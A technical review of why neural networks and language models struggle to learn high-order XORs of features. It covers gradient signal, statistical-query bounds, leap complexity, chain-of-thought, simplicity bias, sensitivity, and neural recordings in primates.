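Picking out the relevant weights reliably takes perhaps 10 to 20 times as many examples. The 40 networks that failed to learn the 16-way XOR of 64 features, when trained on it alone, had received 2 billion examples. By the same formula, the signal would equal the noise only after about 4 × 10^16 examples.

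The labels contain far more information than the gradient captures. With 34 examples labeled by an XOR of six out of 50 features, the chance that any wrong six-way XOR matches every label is less than 1 in 1,000, so a computer that tried all 15.9 million possibilities would almost certainly find the right one. Gradient descent needs many more examples before the gradient points clearly toward the right XOR.

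### Why conjunctions are easier to find

Conjunctions and XORs are very different for gradient descent, although both are exponentially numerous and the counting argument treats them alike. The AND of k balanced features is true on a fraction 2^(−k) of inputs, and on those inputs all k features equal 1. If the AND has the value 1 when true and 0 otherwise, its product with xᵢ therefore averages 2^(−k) for a relevant feature and zero for an irrelevant one, regardless of N. For k = 6 this signal is 0.016, more than 100 times as strong as for a six-way XOR among 50 features.

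The examples where the AND is true also show which features are relevant, because all six relevant features are true in every one of them, while an irrelevant feature is true in about half. A thousand random examples include about 16 where the AND is true, and the chance that any of the 44 irrelevant features is true in all 16 is below 0.1%. A network can find the six features one at a time because each makes a "yes" more likely by itself. With an XOR, knowing the values of five of the six relevant features does not help predict the label.

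Writing the AND as a sum of products gives the same result. For three features,

a AND b AND c = (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)/8 = (1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃)/8

The AND contains every product of its features, including the single features, with equal weight. The XOR consists of the last product alone.

Very high-order ANDs of balanced features are also hard to learn, but only because they are rarely true. An AND of 30 such features is true on about one input in a billion. The contrast between XORs and ANDs applies only to what training can learn, since a probe can read the XOR of two features once the network has learned their AND.

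### The statistical-query bound

A result from learning theory shows that a different architecture would not remove the obstacle. In 1993, Kearns introduced the statistical-query model, in which a learner can only choose a function of the features and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receive its average over examples with an error of up to τ. A gradient over a batch of B examples is an average of this kind, with τ around 1/√B. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that Kearns's result for XORs therefore applies to training with approximate gradients.

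The proof uses the fact that XORs of different sets of balanced, independent features are uncorrelated. The squares of any one query's correlations with all the XORs therefore add up to at most 1, so the query can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. For all the others, the same answer is accurate enough, so it doesn't help the learner tell them apart. Each query rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, so a learner needs on the order of τ² C(N, k) queries.

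Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, express this as a budget for a network with r weights and T training steps. If

r T / (τ² δ) ≤ C(N, k) / 2

then there is a k-way XOR for which, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the weights remain independent of the target throughout training. Take a network with a billion weights, a million steps and batches of a million examples. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, r T/τ² is 10^21. There are about 2.6 × 10^23 XORs of 10 out of 1,000 features, so for at least one of them the chance of learning anything is below 1%.

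The bound assumes that the features are balanced and independent, that the errors in the gradient can be worst-case, and that the learner has no access to single examples. A learner with access to single examples can find the XOR quickly by Gaussian elimination, because each label gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which features are relevant. This takes about N examples and N³ steps, as long as the labels contain no errors. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that gradient descent can also learn XORs in a polynomial number of steps if the batches are small enough and the starting weights are specially designed.

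Ordinary networks are unlikely to implement Gaussian elimination by accident. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, networks still learned a three-way XOR of 50 features when 49% of the labels were flipped at random, which would make Gaussian elimination fail. Random noise in the gradient doesn't help much either. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) shows that noise keeps the weights moving even when the average gradient is zero, but that training on XORs still fails unless the gradients are exponentially precise or training runs for exponentially many steps.

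Such theorems concern the worst case. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) uses XORs to prove that gradient descent cannot efficiently learn every function a ReLU network can represent, but notes that gradient descent may still learn most of them.

### Hidden progress before a sudden drop

Gradient descent can learn low-order XORs with an amount of computation not far above the bound. Barak and colleagues trained networks on XORs of k out of N features, with k from 2 to 4 and N of 10, 20 or 30. They tried 15 designs, from single neurons with wave-shaped activation functions to two-layer networks with 1,000 neurons. With a suitable learning rate, every design reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs, even with one new example per step. Transformers also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. On small problems, the number of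 steps grew as a power of N, with an exponent roughly proportional to k. The exponent increased for larger N.

In most designs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. Training does not appear to be a random search for the right features, because a random search would sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. The time a run took also depended far more on its starting weights than on which examples it received.

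During the plateau, the relevant weights were growing steadily. Every example pushes them slightly in a consistent direction and adds random noise. After t examples, the pushes add up in proportion to t but the noise only in proportion to √t, so the pushes eventually outweigh the noise. The loss began to fall visibly once the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones. For an idealized network and XORs of three or more features, Barak and colleagues proved that the error rate stays at or above 49% for almost the entire training time. Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks covers only even k, starting weights of 1 and −1, and batches on the order of N^k examples.

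One experiment tested whether layers can learn an XOR one after another. It used networks whose neurons square their input, so each layer can form only products of two quantities. The first layer gets no signal about a four-way XOR if it trains alone, but later layers supply that signal when all layers train together. Trained this way, networks with two squaring layers learned four-way XORs within 20,000 steps, and networks with three learned a few seven- and eight-way XORs drawn from 10 to 30 features within 500,000 steps.

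Gradient descent learns XORs of two features much more easily than XORs of three or more. Glasgow (2023) proved in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the XOR of two out of N balanced features from about N examples, times a power of log N. Methods that keep the hidden layer close to its random starting weights need on the order of N² examples. For 1,000 features, that is about a thousand examples versus a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

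Glasgow's proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the network's output is close to zero and the neurons develop independently. The gradient on a neuron's weight for a is roughly proportional to its weight for b, and vice versa, so in many neurons the two weights reinforce each other and grow exponentially. In the second phase, the neurons that have learned the pair develop larger output weights, which makes them grow even faster until they dominate the output. This happens even if only a small fraction of the neurons have learned the pair.

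### Staircases and leaps

A high-order XOR becomes much easier to learn if the target also contains lower-order terms that lead up to it. Compare these two targets:

- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃
- x₁x₂x₃

Both contain the same three-way XOR. In the first, the term x₁ gives the weight of feature 1 a signal of almost one half from the start, whatever N is. As this weight grows, the neuron's activity comes to depend mainly on x₁. This strengthens the second term's signal on the weight of feature 2, which is the average of x₁ · A. With 50 features, this average starts at 0.056 and approaches 0.5 once feature 1 determines whether the neuron is active.

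The signal for feature 3 is the average of x₁x₂ · A. At the start this is only 0.005, even with a suitable bias. The signal rises to 0.25 if the first two weights have grown and the neuron is active only when both features are true. When the target is x₁x₂x₃ alone, nothing makes the first two weights grow first, and all three weights start with a signal of 0.005. With 1,000 features, those starting signals would be 0.00024, while the later signals in the staircase would still reach 0.5 and 0.25.

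*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) generalizes this with a measure called the leap. For a target written as a sum of products, the leap is the largest number of new features that any one product adds, when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase above has a leap of 1, and x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3. The target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of 4, because its last term adds four new features. An AND of any order has a leap of 1, because its sum includes all the smaller products.

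They conjecture that, with one new example per step, a target with leap L takes about N^(L−1) steps, or about N if the leap is 1. For 1,000 features, the staircase would take on the order of a thousand steps and the three-way XOR alone a million. For k ≥ 2, an XOR of 2k features would take about N^(2k−1) steps by itself, but only about N^(k−1) if the target also includes the XOR of k of them.

In a simulation with N = 100 features and 300 neurons, the target was the sum of x₁ and the XORs of the first 5, 9 and 14 features. The loss fell in stages as the network learned x₁ in roughly 100 steps, the five-way and nine-way XORs in on the order of N³, or a million, steps, and the 14-way XOR in on the order of N⁴, or 100 million. By the same rule, learning would take on the order of 10^26 steps if the 14-way XOR were the only target.

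The conjecture covers fully connected networks and targets that depend on a small, fixed number of features, with exceptions for special choices of coefficients. Abbe and colleagues proved a version only for two-layer networks whose layers train one after the other, on certain targets with normally distributed inputs. The evidence for boolean features comes from simulations and the matching lower bounds.

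The leap also explains how the networks learned a 16-way XOR from four-way subtasks. Each subtask required finding only four new features, and the composite task required none. The order of an XOR alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a network will learn it, because that depends on what else lowers the network's loss.

### Unbalanced and correlated features

All these estimates depend on features that are true half the time. Let μ be the average of each feature in the coding with 1 and −1, so that balanced features have μ = 0. The covariance between a k-way XOR and one of its features is, up to a sign,

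μ^(k−1) (1 − μ²)

The covariance between an XOR and each of its features is zero when the features are balanced. If each feature is true 75% of the time, its mean μ is 0.5 (coding true as 1 and false as −1), and a six-way XOR has a covariance of 0.023 with each of its features. That is over 300 times the signal in the balanced case with 50 features, and it does not shrink as the number of features grows.

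For features that are true on 1% of inputs, an XOR is almost the same as an OR, so a network can easily find the features in it one by one. The main obstacle to learning combinations of these sparse features is that the combinations rarely occur. If most features in language models are sparse, the hardness results for balanced XORs apply to only a small fraction of their combinations.

Even when features are balanced, large language models should be able to learn useful XORs of three features, so weak gradients do not explain why learning stops at pairs. Suppose a model has 1,000 such features and an XOR matters on 1% of tokens. The signal is then 100 times weaker than if it mattered on every token, so learning the XOR takes 10,000 times as many examples. A rough estimate is 10^7 tokens for a pair, 10^10 for a triple, 10^13 for four features and 10^16 for five. Large models train on trillions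 of tokens, which would put the cutoff at around four features.

Correlations between features can reveal which ones belong together. Barak and colleagues cite work by Daniely and Malach in which networks learn XORs efficiently from inputs whose relevant features always share the same value. A curriculum can also help if it starts with examples in which most features are false, so that the relevant ones stand out, and later moves on to balanced examples. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studies a method that reveals part of a worked solution during training. Revealing one feature's contribution to a three-way XOR leaves a two-way XOR, which takes about N examples to learn instead of N².

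### Width and luck

A large network can also find an XOR because some of its neurons start out connected to the right features. Edelman and colleagues studied networks in which each neuron initially connects to only a few features. If each neuron connects to 10 out of 50, about one in 76,000 connects to all six features of a given six-way XOR. That neuron receives only 10 features, so its signal is 0.006, compared with 0.00007 for a neuron connected to all 50. It needs about 15,000 examples for the signal to equal the noise, while the fully connected neuron needs 93 million. A layer with several hundred thousand neurons would usually contain at least one neuron with all six connections.

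In their experiments, wider networks trained with repeated passes over a fixed dataset succeeded with fewer examples. Some networks fit the training examples perfectly long before they did well on new ones, a delay known as grokking. Barak and colleagues, who gave their networks new examples at every step, found no comparable gain in speed, even with 3 million neurons. This may be partly because their neurons connected to all the features, so an additional neuron received the same weak signal as the others.

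A wider network can therefore learn with less data and training time, but the bound still requires the product of weights, steps and examples to grow roughly as N^k.

### Intermediate steps in transformers

A language model can break a high-order XOR into two-way XORs by using a chain of thought, in which it writes out intermediate results before its answer. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) arranges the k relevant features as the leaves of a binary tree. An eight-way XOR then becomes seven two-way XORs. Four combine pairs of features, two combine pairs of those results, and one combines the last two results. If the loss counts errors in every intermediate result, and the model receives the correct earlier results during training, a one-layer transformer learns the whole chain in a single gradient update.

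There is a proof that, without intermediate targets, no method based on approximate gradients can learn a random XOR of k out of N features in a polynomial number of steps if k grows in proportion to N. The positive result, for training with intermediate targets, relies on a simplified transformer. Its feedforward layer is fixed in advance to turn the average of two features into their XOR, so training only has to find which two positions to combine at each step.

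Later work reaches similar conclusions for other setups. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn the XOR of a whole sequence from chains of intermediate results. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) shows that one update using only the signs of the gradients is enough to learn every step of such a chain at once.

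The steps help most when they come in a consistent order. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) reports experiments with XORs of k out of 100 features, with k as high as 90. When every training chain combined the features in the same order, the number of examples a transformer needed barely depended on k. When each chain used a random order, the number grew almost in proportion to k, which is still much slower growth than N^(k−1).

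A model that computes a high-order XOR by writing out a chain may not compute it in its activations. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), transformers trained with a chain computed XORs perfectly for inputs of 8 to 256 bits, but their accuracy fell to about 50% when the chain was erased. Other small transformers in the same study, with four layers, learned to answer without a chain in 15 of 18 runs. They were trained with "dense supervision", which provides more training targets than the final answer alone.

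*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how a model can go from writing out the steps of a k-way XOR to computing it directly. Training proceeds in log₂ k stages, as the network gradually learns to perform the steps internally, using log₂ k layers. An XOR of 1,024 features therefore takes 10 layers. Each stage needs slightly more than N² examples, so the total grows only polynomially. Ordinary text seldom spells out the partial results of an arbitrary XOR, so a model trained on it would have to learn most such XORs without this help.

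## Preference for simple functions and the cost to generalisation

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data. If most of them compute simple functions, training will usually produce a simple function, whatever the search method. This preference, known as simplicity bias, could explain why networks learn few feature combinations even when the gradient carries enough information to find more.

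### Which functions random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this preference without training any networks. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, boolean functions of them. The network can express almost all of these functions. The researchers sampled up to 10 billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared.

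If all functions were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. Instead, some functions appeared again and again. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89 r)

By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and about 8% of random networks compute one of the thousand most common functions. If the formula also holds for the rarest functions, probabilities vary by 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion draws are only enough to confirm about the first eight.

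The common functions were simple. To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string and checked how well it compressed. They argue from information theory that the probability of a function f with complexity K has an upper limit of

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b depend on the network's design but not on the function. Other measures of complexity, such as the length of the shortest boolean expression for the function, gave similar results.

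High-order XORs show why the choice of simplicity measure matters. The XOR of all seven features is simple by description length, because you can write its output string by starting with 0 and then seven times appending a copy of the string with 0s and 1s swapped. But a random neuron's output correlates only weakly with a high-order XOR, so random networks should rarely compute one. This is consistent with the formula, which sets only an upper limit on a function's probability and allows a function with a short description to be rare. A preference for simple functions therefore doesn't settle whether networks avoid XORs.

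### How the preference combines with data

Early work on simplicity bias could not easily vary the bias, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success on new data. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) made the bias adjustable by replacing ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped activation function, in a network with ten layers of 40 neurons. With tanh, larger initial weights weaken the preference for simple functions.

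The networks were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any set of 64 training labels, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the remaining inputs. When the target was simple, networks with small initial weights made far fewer errors than networks whose initial weights were eight times as large. The small-weight networks usually found functions simpler than the target, while the large-weight networks found more complex ones. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

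The strength of the preference matters because there are so many complex functions. Each additional bit of complexity doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to have any level of complexity. The networks with small initial weights came close to this balance. If each bit divides the probability by only 2^0.9, functions that are 100 bits more complex are together about 1,000 times as likely. The networks with large initial weights still made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this did not offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

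The same cancellation applies to XORs if their complexity is the number of bits needed to name their features. With 1,000 basic features, naming a pair takes about 19 bits and naming a triple about 27. A particular triple is about 333 times less likely than a particular pair, but there are also about 333 times as many triples. A preference of this strength makes each high-order XOR very improbable, but it doesn't explain why networks would stop at pairs.

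Training data change these probabilities by ruling out functions. If a function f is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs, it fits m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. The probability of ending with f is therefore roughly proportional to

P(f) (1 − ε)^m

A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. As the training set grows, the functions that still fit have complexities closer to the target's. Mingard and colleagues used random networks to estimate how likely each level of complexity was before training, then combined these estimates with the effect of the data. The resulting predictions matched the main trends in networks trained by gradient descent. This is good evidence that the preference for simple functions comes largely from the network's design and initial weights, at least in small networks. But the test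 grouped functions by complexity, so it does not show whether training favours some functions within a group over others.

### Sensitivity

Average sensitivity is a more specific measure than description length, and it separates XORs from other functions. A function's sensitivity at one input is the number of features that would change the output if flipped, and average sensitivity is the mean over all possible inputs. Flipping any feature of an XOR always changes the output, so an XOR of k features has a sensitivity of k at every input. For an AND of k features, flipping one changes the output only when the other k − 1 are all true, so the average sensitivity is k/2^(k−1).

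| Function of seven features | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Always true | 0 |
| AND of all seven | 0.11 |
| One feature | 1 |
| AND of two | 1 |
| XOR of two | 2 |
| Majority vote of all seven | 2.19 |
| Randomly chosen function | about 3.5 |
| XOR of all seven | 7 |

The XOR of seven features has the maximum sensitivity possible for a function of seven features. A high-order AND has very low sensitivity because it is almost always false. A preference for low sensitivity could therefore explain why networks lack high-order XORs, but not why they lack high-order ANDs.

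Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time. They mostly used 20-bit strings and sampled between 75 and 1,000 random networks of each type. When they drew weights from a wide range, the transformers had much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. With the smaller initial weights that researchers normally use, both had low sensitivity, but the transformers' was still lower.

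They then trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random strings of 40 bits with random labels. Two such strings typically differ in about 20 places, so the data barely constrain how a network's output changes when a single bit flips. The sensitivity of a network that fits these labels therefore mainly reflects its own preference. Sensitivity rose gradually during training in both, and the transformers reached nearly zero training error with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. Sensitivity also rose during training on two sets of real texts labeled by sentiment.

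### Why sensitive transformers are fragile

Transformers can represent very sensitive functions in principle. According to *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026), a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot compute the XOR of arbitrarily long inputs if each attention head copies from only one position. Researchers have constructed solutions that use ordinary attention, which averages over positions, but training does not find them in practice.

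Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the gap between what transformers can represent and what they learn. If attention averages over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/n. To turn this small change into a different answer, the network has to amplify it, which it can do through layer normalization. This step divides activations by their standard deviation, so it enlarges them when they barely vary. Hahn and Rofin proved that, if the weights stay within fixed bounds, computing the XOR of the whole input requires amplification that grows without limit as the input gets longer.

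The same amplification magnifies the effects of small changes to the weights. Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows that, for outputs of 1 and −1 and very long inputs, a tiny random change to the weights produces an average squared change in the output of at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a term that shrinks quickly as the network gets wider. This ratio is 1 for an XOR of the whole input, which equals the squared change if every output became 0, halfway between yes and no. For a single feature or a majority vote, the ratio approaches zero. The weights that compute a long XOR therefore lie in a sharp minimum, a narrow region of low loss where the loss rises steeply on all sides. In experiments, training on longer inputs made the loss landscape steeper for XOR but not noticeably for majority vote.

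Later work supports the connection between sensitivity and sharpness. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) considers a construction in which a feedforward layer stores which totals are odd. For an XOR of k features, the stored function must switch between yes and no k times, so XORs of more features need larger weights and produce a more sharply curved loss. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites evidence that less sensitive functions also tend to have flatter minima when their inputs are not yes-or-no features. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) notes that a chain of thought greatly reduces the sharpness, which fits the finding that transformers learn long XORs far more easily with intermediate steps.

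Sharpness is a less reliable measure than sensitivity, because rescaling the weights can make a flat minimum sharp without changing the function. The theorem also concerns XORs that grow with the length of the input. An XOR of three features has a sensitivity of 3 however long the text is, so the theorem is no reason to expect transformers to be biased against it. The theorem also doesn't cover features that are already in the same activation vector, which a feedforward layer can combine without averaging over positions.

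### Readable groupings and transfer to new conditions

Neuroscientists have also studied how combining features can make a readout work less well in new conditions. A neuron has mixed selectivity if its response depends on several variables. If its response is a weighted sum of a and b, the mixing is linear, and the responses of many such neurons place the four possible inputs at the corners of a parallelogram. A neuron that responds especially strongly when a and b are both true mixes them nonlinearly and can move the points out of the parallelogram's plane.

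Two measures describe the consequences. Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of linear decoders over all ways of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. Cross-condition generalization is the accuracy of a decoder on conditions missing from its training data. For example, *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* describes a decoder trained to tell circles from triangles using only red stimuli, then tested on blue ones.

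For two yes-or-no variables, there are four conditions and three ways to divide them equally: by a, by b and by a XOR b. Suppose the activations have perpendicular coordinates for a, b and their XOR, and that the XOR coordinate has a strength of s relative to the other two. Without noise, the two measures are:

| Strength of XOR (s) | Shattering dimensionality | Generalization for a and b | Generalization for XOR |
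|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | at most 92% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The first row is the square without an XOR coordinate, where accuracy on XOR can't exceed 75%, which lowers the average accuracy to 92%. An XOR decoder trained only on (1, 0) and (0, 0) learns to decode a instead, so it is wrong on both remaining conditions. The third row is the regular tetrahedron, which represents a, b and their XOR in the same way, so no decoder generalises to new conditions.

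In the second row, a faint XOR makes every grouping readable without disrupting the readouts for a and b. Similarly, probes for ordinary features in language models can still work when weaker XORs are present. The harm to generalisation is therefore a reason for a network's XORs to be weak, but not necessarily absent.

### Recordings from brains

The prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and memory, shows strong nonlinear mixing. In one memory experiment, monkeys saw two of four objects in sequence and later had to recognize or recall them. The first object, second object and type of test gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. Neuroscientists recorded 237 neurons and resampled their responses to estimate how a larger population would behave. With enough neurons, the activity reached the maximum of 24 dimensions, so a linear readout could produce any of the 2^24 yes-or-no groupings of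 the conditions. Simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable produced fewer than eight dimensions.

The number of dimensions of the neural activity fell when monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, although decoders could still identify both objects just as well. The fall disappeared when the researchers removed the nonlinear part of the neurons' responses, so errors coincided with a loss of combinations and not of the separate features. This correlation suggests, but does not prove, that the animals used the combinations.

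Reading all 2^24 groupings of the 24 conditions requires only about 24 dimensions, even though the number of groupings grows exponentially with the number of conditions. Five yes-or-no features can produce 32 conditions, more than the 24 used here, so the result provides little evidence about larger numbers of features.

In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) found a compromise like the one in the table's second row. They recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas of two monkeys. The monkeys had to hold or release a button in response to each of four images, and correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards changed without warning. The task thus had three yes-or-no variables (context, reward and action) and eight conditions, which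 can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways.

Just before the monkeys could respond to a new image, decoders could read most of these groupings from each area, with average accuracies of 70% to 75%. But few decoders worked on conditions missing from their training data. The ones that generalized best were for context and reward in all three areas and for action in the two prefrontal areas. After the image appeared, average accuracy rose to 88% or 89%. In one prefrontal area, decoders could then read context with about 90% accuracy but did not generalize at all.

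The 35 groupings include the XOR of all three variables, but the results do not necessarily show that brains represent three-way XORs, because images can supply such combinations directly. In an example from Bernardi and colleagues, the XOR of context and reward indicates which of two images is on the screen, so a brain that recognizes the image does not have to compute the XOR from those two variables.

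On error trials, generalization for context fell by 0.11 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each prefrontal area. The average drops in ordinary decoding accuracy were 0.05 to 0.07, but their uncertainty was much larger and they were not significant. Bernardi and colleagues contrast the two results, but the data do not clearly show that errors affect only generalization.

Other experiments suggest that brains strengthen whichever variables a task needs, including XORs. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, monkeys learned a task that involved context, shape and their XOR. At first, neurons that distinguished the contexts with one pair of colors did not tend to do so with another pair (a correlation of −0.15, not significantly different from zero). After learning, the correlation was 0.37. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity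 neurons*, mice saw two cues whose XOR determined the direction of the reward. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, a region involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about this XOR when the mice made errors.

### Networks that learn several tasks

Training can produce this compromise in artificial networks. Bernardi and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to report whether images of the digits 1 to 8 showed an odd number and whether they showed a number greater than 4. All 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four could be decoded from the last hidden layer, with an average accuracy of 96%, but only the two splits that the network had learned to report generalized better than chance.

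One of the other 33 groupings is the XOR of "odd" and "greater than 4", which is true for 1, 3, 6 and 8. No output required this grouping, but it was still readable. The network did not need to combine the two features to make it so, because images of different digits already differ. Training emphasized the useful groupings without erasing the rest.

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied how the number and kind of tasks affect the representations a network learns. They scrambled five continuous variables into an input code with about 190 dimensions and trained networks on yes-or-no tasks. Each task divided the space of the five variables with a random flat boundary. After training on a single task, the activations varied mostly along one direction. With eight tasks, readouts trained on half of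 the space were over 90% accurate on the other half.

Training on many tasks has this effect because the answers all depend on the same few variables. With P tasks and five variables, the answers vary mainly along at most five directions, even if P is much larger. Strengthening these directions helps with all the tasks, so training makes them dominate the activations.

Johnston and Fusi also tested tasks without this structure. They divided the range of each of the five variables into two or three parts and randomly assigned a "yes" or "no" to every resulting cell. With two parts per variable, there are 32 cells, so each task is a random boolean function of five yes-or-no features. Networks trained only on these tasks did not develop readouts that generalized well. But networks trained on 15 flat-boundary tasks and more than 45 random ones still represented the five variables in a form that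 generalized well, and added a smaller nonlinear component for each random task.

This result is better explained by usefulness than by a fixed preference for simplicity, because the same kind of network represented the variables separately or mixed them depending on its tasks. It also suggests why basic features could be more salient than combinations even when both are useful, because many tasks share a basic feature, while a particular combination may serve only one.

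### Data that require an XOR

A preference for simple functions matters only where the training data leave the answer open. Suppose a network is trained on three of the four possible inputs for features a and b, with the answer "no" for (0, 0) and "yes" for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both OR and XOR fit these examples, and a preference for low sensitivity favors OR. A reliable example of (1, 1) with the answer "no" rules out OR, however strong the preference was. If the features are rare, however, the network may train for a long time before such an example appears.

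The preference can even help a network learn an XOR of a few features, because such an XOR is simpler than a function that memorizes noise. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on functions that depend on only a few bits of a longer string, including XORs of 4 out of 40 bits. Such an XOR has a sensitivity of 4, compared with about 20 for a random function of 40 bits. Transformers generalized almost perfectly on a range of these functions, even when 10% of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs fit the wrong labels and did poorly on new strings.

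The bias toward simple functions at initialization therefore survives training, but networks can still learn XORs that the data require. The bias would matter more for XORs that a language model doesn't need. If other features never vary in the training data, feature a and its XORs with them all fit equally well, and the bias leads the network to learn a.

### Overlap with weak gradients and usefulness

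For high-order XORs of balanced features, the explanations from simplicity bias and weak gradients both rest on the weak correlation between a random neuron's response and the XOR, so they are not independent evidence.

Simplicity bias explains why a network learns one function rather than another when several fit the data and training could reach any of them. Weak gradients don't explain this, and neither does usefulness if all the functions lower the training loss equally. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, trained networks agreed with randomly sampled ones, which supports simplicity bias as a separate influence.

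These experiments measured only the function that a whole network computes, not the combinations in its hidden layers. A network with a simple output can still have many readable combinations there that it doesn't use, as the digit network did. Showing that simplicity bias extends to hidden layers would require evidence that networks with fewer internal combinations occupy more of the space of possible weights, which none of these experiments tested.

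The harm to generalisation could also discourage strong XORs in hidden layers, but only if training penalises it. Gradient descent responds to errors on training examples, not to errors a readout might make in conditions missing from those examples. Language model training constantly introduces new text, which may provide this penalty. Errors on that text would train a later layer to rely on a instead of a XOR b, but would not necessarily remove the XOR from the layer before it.
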